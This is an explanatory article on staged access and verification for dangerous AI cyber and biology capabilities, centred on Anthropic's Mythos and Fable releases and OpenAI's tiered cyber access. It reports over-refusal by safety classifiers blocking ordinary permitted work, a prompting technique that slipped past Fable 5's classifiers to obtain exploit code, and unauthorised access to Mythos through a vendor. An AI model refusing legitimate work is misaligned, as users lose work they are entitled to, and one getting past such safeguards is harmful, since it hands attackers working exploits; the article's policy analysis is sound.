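# Staged access controls and waiting periods for dangerous AI capabilities

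## What staged access, waiting periods and default rules are

A security researcher asks an AI model to write code that breaks into a piece of software through a flaw, to prove that an attacker could do so. The code would show the software's owner how urgent the repair is, but a thief could use it unchanged. The company that runs the model has to decide whether the model should answer.

Under *staged access*, a developer or government opens a capability in steps, to more people or with fewer restrictions each time, and takes each step only when stated conditions hold. A *waiting period* sets how long an applicant waits, and a *default rule* sets what happens if the reviewer hasn't decided by the end of that time. The AI capabilities at issue are mainly in hacking and biology, and most are *dual-use*, meaning useful for both protection and attack.

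Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, currently bases its answer to the researcher on who is asking. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), any customer may use Claude to review code or patch a known flaw, but someone who wants to validate exploits may be blocked and then has to apply for verification.

### Models, users and requests

A restriction can apply to a model (whether the developer may release it), a user (whether that person may have access to the model) or a request (whether the model may answer it).

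Release decisions depend mostly on capability thresholds. The developer tests a model for, say, its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, compares the result with a level set in advance, and withholds the model if it has passed that level and the safeguards aren't ready. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compared the published policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting a release in nine.

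A *verified user* is a person or organisation whose identity and purpose the provider has checked before giving them wider access. Anthropic asks an individual for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work.

The usual tool for single requests is a *safeguard classifier*, a separate program that scans requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of its strongest public models, and may pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

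These restrictions can substitute for one another. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with strong safeguards, and on the same day gave a few trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Whether the model was available by then depends on which users and which requests one means.

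### Delays, defaults and levels

A *fixed delay* is a set period that must pass before access or release, whatever a check finds. For example, in OpenAI's programme for security professionals, a member who has lost every means of signing in can start account recovery with a valid recovery key but must wait 48 hours before finishing it. This presumably gives the rightful owner of a stolen key time to notice.

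Longer delays have other purposes. They can give reviewers time to check, and defenders time to repair their software before attackers get a tool that finds its flaws. They can also give an enraged buyer time to calm down, which is one argument for waiting periods on gun purchases. Only the cooling-off delay works without anyone having to use the time for a task. Delaying a model's release by a month protects nobody if defenders don't repair their software during that month.

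Default rules determine whether an applicant can go ahead without a reviewer's decision. Under a *default-allow rule*, the applicant may go ahead if the reviewer has not decided by a deadline. For example, a US gun dealer may generally go ahead with a sale if a federal background check is still open after three business days. Under a *default-deny rule*, the applicant gets no access until the reviewer approves. Anthropic's verification programme is default-deny, so applicants keep waiting if the company misses its target for a decision. The target is two days for the lowest level of access and two weeks for the next, and there is no target for the highest. In October 2026 Anthropic was already warning that high demand was delaying the two-week reviews. OpenAI's rule is that "approval is not automatic."

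The choice between the two rules decides who pays for a slow reviewer. Suppose that a share $q$ of $N$ applications is still undecided at the deadline, and that a share $p$ of those undecided ones is dangerous. Default-allow then lets $Nqp$ dangerous applicants through, while default-deny keeps $Nq(1-p)$ harmless ones waiting. If each dangerous admission does harm $D$ and each harmless applicant's wait costs $W$, default-allow is the cheaper rule only when

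$$pD < (1-p)W.$$

If one applicant in a hundred is dangerous, approval by default does less damage only when $D$ is less than 99 times $W$. That is plausible for a garden shed permit, but hard to believe when $W$ is a bug hunter's lost week and $D$ is a break-in at a hospital. The share $q$ doesn't affect which rule is better, so a faster reviewer reduces the damage under both. The share $p$ must be estimated carefully, because undecided cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Reviewers get stuck where records are thin or contradictory, and dangerous applicants may well be more common in those cases than among all applicants.

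An *access level* is one step in a staged system, with its own entry conditions and permitted uses. Its main purpose is a smaller first exposure: if something goes wrong, it goes wrong among a limited number of known people. Anthropic has three levels:

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
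| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

The division between levels is awkward for the researcher in the opening case if she works alone. Confirming that a flaw is real belongs to the first level, but developing an exploit belongs to the second, which individuals cannot apply for. However, levels soften a default-deny rule, because an organisation that applies for a higher level and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues.

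### How a check goes wrong

A *false negative* is a dangerous user, request or model that the check lets through. A *false positive* is a harmless one that the check stops. A *record error* is a missing, late or wrong entry in the data a check relies on, and it can cause a false negative or a false positive.

The clearest cases involve requests. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a false positive from that April. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to pick out interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks (small scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change to some code) and got an error message about a policy violation. Amazon researchers found the opposite error, a way of prompting Fable 5 that the classifiers should have stopped but didn't. The model identified several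 software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. This may not have been dangerous, since Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, though the company was judging its own product. A record error can be as small as one missing field. An approved OpenAI customer who leaves the programme's setting out of a request to the model GPT-6.1 Terra gets the standard safeguards, as an unapproved user would.

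With users, the typical false negative is someone with genuine papers and bad intentions, such as a licensed tester who turns the tool on a company that never hired him. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its identity and purpose checks to prevent all misuse. A false positive would be an honest testing firm that opened eight months ago and has no industry credentials yet. It fails because Anthropic wants such firms to have been registered for at least a year before they get Red Team Access. Record errors here are faults in the verification system itself. OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked some users to apply again, with no guarantee of success. It called this "our error" but did not explain whether the fault had let in people who should have been kept out.

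Mistakes about whole models are harder to establish. If testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, they record too low a score, and the developer may release a dangerous model because of it. This is a record error leading to a false negative, and METR found commitments to such thorough testing in only seven of the twelve policies. A missing record can also cause everyone to lose access to a model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

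### Why a tighter check stops more harmless people

The same request can be harmful or harmless. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone who has stolen it. A classifier can only score such requests by how suspicious they look, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold blocks more attackers but also more programmers.

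Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band a "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

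When attackers are rare, catching a few more of them can mean refusing many more harmless requests. Suppose 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful. A check that catches 90% of them and wrongly stops 2% of the rest misses 10 attacks and blocks 1,998 harmless requests. A stricter check that catches 99% and wrongly stops 10% misses one attack and blocks 9,990 harmless requests. That is 888 more wrong refusals for each of the nine extra attacks caught. The stricter check may still be worthwhile if the attacks are bad enough, but judging that requires counts of both kinds of error.

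A developer can ease this trade-off by improving the check or the information available to it. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier and reports that it now triggers on many fewer harmless requests than at launch, while still blocking clearly harmful and dual-use ones. A developer can also learn more about the person making the request. According to Anthropic's account of its hacking safeguards, a legitimate exploit differs from a criminal one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Neither fact is reliably in the text of the request, so even a much better classifier would leave some of these cases unresolved.

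### From release dates to verified identity

Developers first staged access by model size, not by users' identity. In 2019 OpenAI worried that its language model GPT-2, which could write passable articles, would be used for fake news and spam. It published the model in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), adds that the time between releases allowed it to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version could still change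 its plan for the largest one.

In November OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 after all. People surveyed by researchers at Cornell University had rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the largest was only slightly more convincing than the next largest. Another of OpenAI's partners had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

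It is unclear from the record whether holding GPT-2 back was a false positive. Months of little apparent misuse of the smaller versions are weak evidence of what the largest would have done, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. The case against the final wait is stronger, because others had released larger language models since August and OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that several outside researchers had meanwhile replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part.

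Each step of the GPT-2 release was also irreversible, because OpenAI released the model's files. Anyone can download and run such an *open-weight model*, and its developer cannot later withdraw access. Offering a model first through the company's own service does little to help if the files leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose files leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

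Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers permanently keep a model's files private. Under *structured access*, people use the model through a service the developer controls. The developer can set rules on who uses the model and for what, watch for violations, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Users have no copy of the model from which to remove the safeguards. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as an example, because its smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones and nothing stopped people from modifying them. His early example was its successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an online interface.

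Shevlane himself raises the objection that this lets a company with something to sell decide who gets what. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also argues that free downloads don't distribute power in the way people assume, because each user can do as he likes with the model but has no say over what others do with it. The second point seems right, though it does little for a person whom a company has wrongly turned away. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that outside auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering finding.

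GPT-3 was already limited to approved users, but a verified identity now also determines which safeguards apply to the same model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggested, as future research, classifiers that would let "trusted researchers" through and stop others. In February 2026, OpenAI launched a pilot that it described as an "identity and trust-based framework" for hacking capabilities. By October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), verified professionals could apply for reduced blocking on models that refuse most cyber work from everyone else. Release dates still matter, but a member of the public may now wait indefinitely for something that a verified tester already has. Biology lags behind cybersecurity in this respect. As of July 2026, *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions models should refuse, recommended wider access for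 verified scientists and noted that nobody had yet deployed such verification systematically for AI.

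## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. The model's hacking ability came from its skill at writing and reasoning about code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

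### What Mythos Preview could do

The announcement described three findings that developers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

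The UK government's AI Security Institute, which is separate from Anthropic, ran two kinds of test on the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps from first scouting to full takeover. The institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

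The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no staff watching for intruders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part before reaching the industrial part. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

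Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, examined whether the model's hacking abilities were overhyped. It separated finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, since an attacker needs both. After collecting about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, it judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits. Anthropic conceded in May that many models already on sale could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated flaws. The charge of exaggeration therefore has some force against the claim that only Mythos could find serious bugs, but much less against the claim that it could turn them into working attacks. That ability matters more to the case for keeping the model from the public.

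### Why Anthropic held it back, and who got in

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the company had no safeguards good enough to stop people misusing it. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. But it expected other companies to build similar models soon, and perhaps release them without such safeguards, so keeping Mythos private could only delay such misuse.

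The head start from a restricted release protects a piece of software only if defenders find the flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it before an attacker has an equally good model. How long the head start lasts depends on how fast rival developers catch up.

At the launch, Anthropic named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, and to test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Members were to share what they learned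 with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Many came from industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose the new members because a successful attack on any of their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

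This is a sensible way to choose if the aim is to protect as many people as possible while admitting few organisations. But it favours organisations that would suffer the most damage, and a large organisation is also likely to have many employees and suppliers through whom the model could leak.

### Flaws found, confirmed and repaired

Anthropic published its first figures on May 22, in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some come from the partners' work on their own software, and the rest from Anthropic's work on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

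The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The update gives examples but no total for how many of these had been confirmed or fixed. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

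For the open-source scan, Anthropic gave a count at each stage:

| Stage, as of May 22 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found and rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Mythos Preview was usually right that a flaw existed but less reliable about its severity. Of the 1,752 flaws that people checked, 165 were not real, 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated, and 1,094 were confirmed as high or critical. Anthropic calculates that if the unchecked flaws are confirmed at the same rate, the scan will yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws. Not all of the 530 reported flaws come from the 1,094, because some maintainers asked to receive reports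 before anyone had checked them. The severity in those reports was still Claude's own estimate.

The press sometimes conflated the two efforts. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* set the 10,000 flaws found by partners beside a count of 97 repairs to open-source flaws of any severity, which makes the repair rate look like 1%. The fairer comparison is 75 repairs out of 530 reported flaws, or 14%.

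The number of repairs is still low, and Anthropic gave three explanations. It was early in the 90 days that its policy normally allows before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too small. Finally, the maintainers had too much work. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already repaired, so the typical wait will be longer.

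Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed serious flaws. It wanted to report them as quickly as possible, but faster reporting would have added to the maintainers' load. Holding them back was also risky, because the list would be very valuable to a thief.

A comparison in the same update suggests that access to the model was not what limited repairs. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes repairs, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was on general sale. The severities may differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. On this evidence, the head start most helped organisations with paid staff to use it, and did much less for the volunteers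 whose code those organisations also rely on.

### Fable for the public, Mythos for selected users

On June 9 Anthropic stopped withholding its strongest model and offered it in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected users. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a weaker model handles certain requests to Fable 5 about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as requests that might help someone copy Fable 5 by training another model on its answers. Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both models were available from then on, except during the June suspension.

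Anthropic blocks ambiguous hacking requests on Fable 5 as well as clearly dangerous ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* quotes Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, on a college student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software. Anthropic considers this request ambiguous because the student may well want to repair the software. Fable 5 would refuse it, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead.

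When Fable refuses a request, the user therefore often gets a weaker answer instead of none. This makes false positives less harmful, especially for people with easy questions. A researcher looking for a flaw that only the stronger model can find gets little from the substitute. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API also have to set up the fallback themselves, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains for a later version.

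Fortune (2026) reports an early figure from Anthropic that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any fallback. This figure covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security or biology, so a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems) would see fallbacks in far more than 5% of sessions. The figure also does not separate correct refusals from wrong ones.

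Fable's safeguards seem to reduce its performance only slightly outside the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. This is the best argument for releasing a model in two versions. Under the April arrangement, people with harmless uses, such as accountants, could not use the strongest model because others might use it for crimes such as hacking a bank. After June, Anthropic withheld it only for requests in the restricted fields.

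### How a blocked user asks for more

A Fable user whose security work is blocked can first try another model. Anthropic's Opus 5, which followed in July, had looser safeguards, which the company expected to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to SecurityWeek. Anyone could use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities, but it still blocked penetration testing, writing exploits, and searching for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code the user may not have.

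Users who wanted more access had to apply to the Cyber Verification Program. In the summer, the program covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so approval did not lift blocks on Fable. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* distinguishes high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, from work that has almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware. Approved users could get blocks lifted only for the dual-use work.

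It was harder to request access to Mythos itself. On the day of the June launch, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a formal programme to decide who got Mythos 5, with no date for it. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for its own restricted models. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, but only to scan their code and suggest repairs.

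In October, the verification programme began offering Mythos 5.1 at all three access levels. Independent researchers with paid accounts could apply for the lowest level to use Mythos for defensive work, six months after Anthropic had limited the model's predecessor to about 50 organisations. Verification gives applicants access to Mythos, with safeguards set for their access level, but does not unlock Fable. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos use for 30 days to check for misuse.

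### Unauthorised users reached Mythos

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking.

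Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone further.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic had vetted a member badly. The outsiders were a false negative of a different kind, people who never went through the check at all. Anthropic had chosen its members for the importance of their software, but it also had to trust the suppliers through which the model could be reached. A longer list makes this worse. Suppose that each admitted organisation, together with its suppliers, has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ organisations does so is

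$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

which is about 40% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, and the real risks surely differ between members. The point is that expanding a programme fourfold without making it leakier requires each member to become much more secure.

Anthropic's later rules put more weight on this, and organisations that apply for the higher levels must now confirm that they run background checks, use devices they control and limit outgoing network connections. Retained data can also help Anthropic notice outsiders who still get in. These measures burden small firms and might not have stopped the people in April, but they address the leak, which stricter selection of members would not.

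### Large firms first, small maintainers later

The complaint about favouritism is partly about who got access first. IAPS, a policy institute, treats the danger as real and urgent. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". That leaves out the 40 or so other members, though most of the named partners were very large companies. A bank or security company with early access can also tell its customers that it has a tool its competitors can't get. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview.

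Anthropic argues for starting with large firms because their code runs in other organisations' systems, so one repair protects many people. In June it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, the project's roughly 200 members were at most about 0.1% of those in need. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right one to run such projects, which partly answers the objection that a private company shouldn't be choosing who gets access.

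From April, small maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source. Anthropic's commitments that month were up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in cash for organisations that support open-source security. In August it added a fund with $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source flaws or automate the work. Most of this support was in credits, although the shortage was of people to check and repair the flaws the model found. Credits do help if the model writes good repairs, and many partners were using Mythos Preview to write them by June, but a volunteer still has to decide whether to trust each repair.

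### Published rules and unpublished refusals

Anthropic has become more open about its rules since April. At the launch, it described in general terms the members it wanted. In June, it estimated the damage they could suffer but did not explain how it calculated the estimate. Neither announcement named the 40 or so additional members or the 150 newcomers. Since October, Anthropic has published reasons why it may refuse an organisation. The organisation's main business may not be defensive, or Anthropic may be unable to confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over access, and is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

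These criteria leave a lot of discretion. An honest company could fail because its country has intrusive laws, and it can't tell from the list how much its location counts. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest level without a new approval for current models, so an organisation that Anthropic admitted hurriedly in April keeps its access, while a newcomer must pass a joint review with the US government.

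In July the programme's rules included an appeals section, in which Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It offered a form for applicants who thought they had been wrongly refused, and for approved users whom the classifiers still blocked. The later rules have no appeals section. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Reapplying is more useful to someone who left out a certificate than to someone whose complete application was misjudged by a reviewer.

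Applicants can find out what evidence to send, but not how often Anthropic turns away people who sent it. Neither the announcements nor the rules give the number of applications, refusals, successful appeals, or approved users Anthropic has removed for misuse.

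## OpenAI's access levels for verified cybersecurity users

OpenAI began verifying security professionals two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose a few organisations to receive its model, while OpenAI released its own generally, with safeguards that it offered to loosen for people who could prove their identity.

### From a pilot to Blue and Red

The programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began on February 5, 2026, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. A High rating requires extra safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and added classifiers that sent suspicious requests to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged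 that these measures could also affect honest developers and security staff, who could verify their identity to be blocked less often. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

On April 14, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced more access levels and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 retrained to refuse less security work. The model could, for example, examine a compiled program for malware without the source code. Only users at the highest levels could get it, and OpenAI started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

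GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7 for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at different access levels. One user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 blocks the request or offers something safer, such as a scanner for affected versions. The same model with Trusted Access writes the exploit and a guide to using it. The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program for attacking live targets and tests it on a local server.

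OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to accept more hacking requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much better at hacking. At that point, a higher access level therefore mostly expanded what users were allowed to do. CyberMaterial reports that OpenAI updated the model in June for about 30 partners. The new version could reproduce 85.6% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, up from 81.8%.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates from all the leading developers' models. OpenAI responded by creating two access levels under the name Daybreak, which it also uses for its security products. *Daybreak Blue* gives approved users a general-purpose model without the system-level safeguards that screen requests from outside the model. The first such model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was initially available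 only to government-approved customers. *Daybreak Red* adds models trained specifically for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### What the completion figures measure

OpenAI published four figures with the new levels, in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
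| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test covers only advanced requests that most defenders rarely make, such as building a chain of exploits, getting round a login or turning an ordinary user's access into an administrator's. Blue's low figure therefore doesn't mean that it refuses most of defenders' requests. The test doesn't measure how often Blue refuses to review code or analyse malware, which is the work OpenAI designed it for.

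The figures are also OpenAI's own, from an internal test. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests or explain how the company chose them. OpenAI describes the test as measuring how often a model responds, so a request may count as completed even if the exploit is bad.

The two lowest figures do tell us something about which safeguard does the blocking. Blue removes the system-level safeguards but leaves the model's own training in place, and the model still refuses 98% of the requests. Let $c$ be the share of the remaining answers that the system-level safeguards would have stopped. Then

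$$(1-c)\times 2.0\% = 1.5\%,$$

so $c$ is 25%. In a set of 200 requests, that quarter would be a single request, so the exact share means little. The large effect comes from retraining the model, which OpenAI did for the Cyber versions.

In one of OpenAI's examples of what the retraining allows, a user requests a program that bypasses the prompts protecting saved passwords on a Mac and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. A thief can use such cookies to enter someone's accounts without a password. Of the four combinations of model and access, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A hired tester may need such a program to show a client what an intruder could take, but criminals write the same kind of program to steal. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would still block for Trusted Access users.

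The 95% figure means that the model wrongly refuses about one in twenty advanced requests from honest Red users. A dishonest Red user who sent the same requests would presumably get help with about as many, unless OpenAI's monitoring stopped him. The figure measures how far OpenAI has reduced false positives for approved users, and there is no matching figure for false negatives.

Red's specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but scored worse at finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter and less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access did best on a harder exploit-writing test with a limit of 300 steps. A team that mostly finds and repairs flaws in its own code may therefore have lost little by staying on Blue.

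### GPT-6 Astra and the models after it

On September 1, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, was its first to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. Because of that rating, it planned to give Astra's full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. Two days later, it began releasing a version for general use that refuses advanced cyber requests. This split resembles Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos.

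OpenAI has since slowly widened access to Astra. Organisations with Red approval can now use it with fewer refusals. OpenAI said it was working on the same for Blue users, who could meanwhile use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with fewer refusals. By the end of November, Blue users could get fewer refusals on Astra too, but only if their organisation also had Red approval. Researchers working alone still get the standard safeguards on Astra.

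The rules now differ from model to model, as OpenAI sets out on its help page:

| Model | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
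| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue approval therefore may not apply to the next model. OpenAI seems to loosen the safeguards on its newest models for Red organisations first, so individuals with Blue approval usually work with older or weaker models.

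OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, adding a further step at the top of its access levels. It rated the model Critical and gave it first to selected Red customers. It planned to include all Red customers over the following weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. On the same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer. At the end of November, GPT-6 Cyber still required separate approval.

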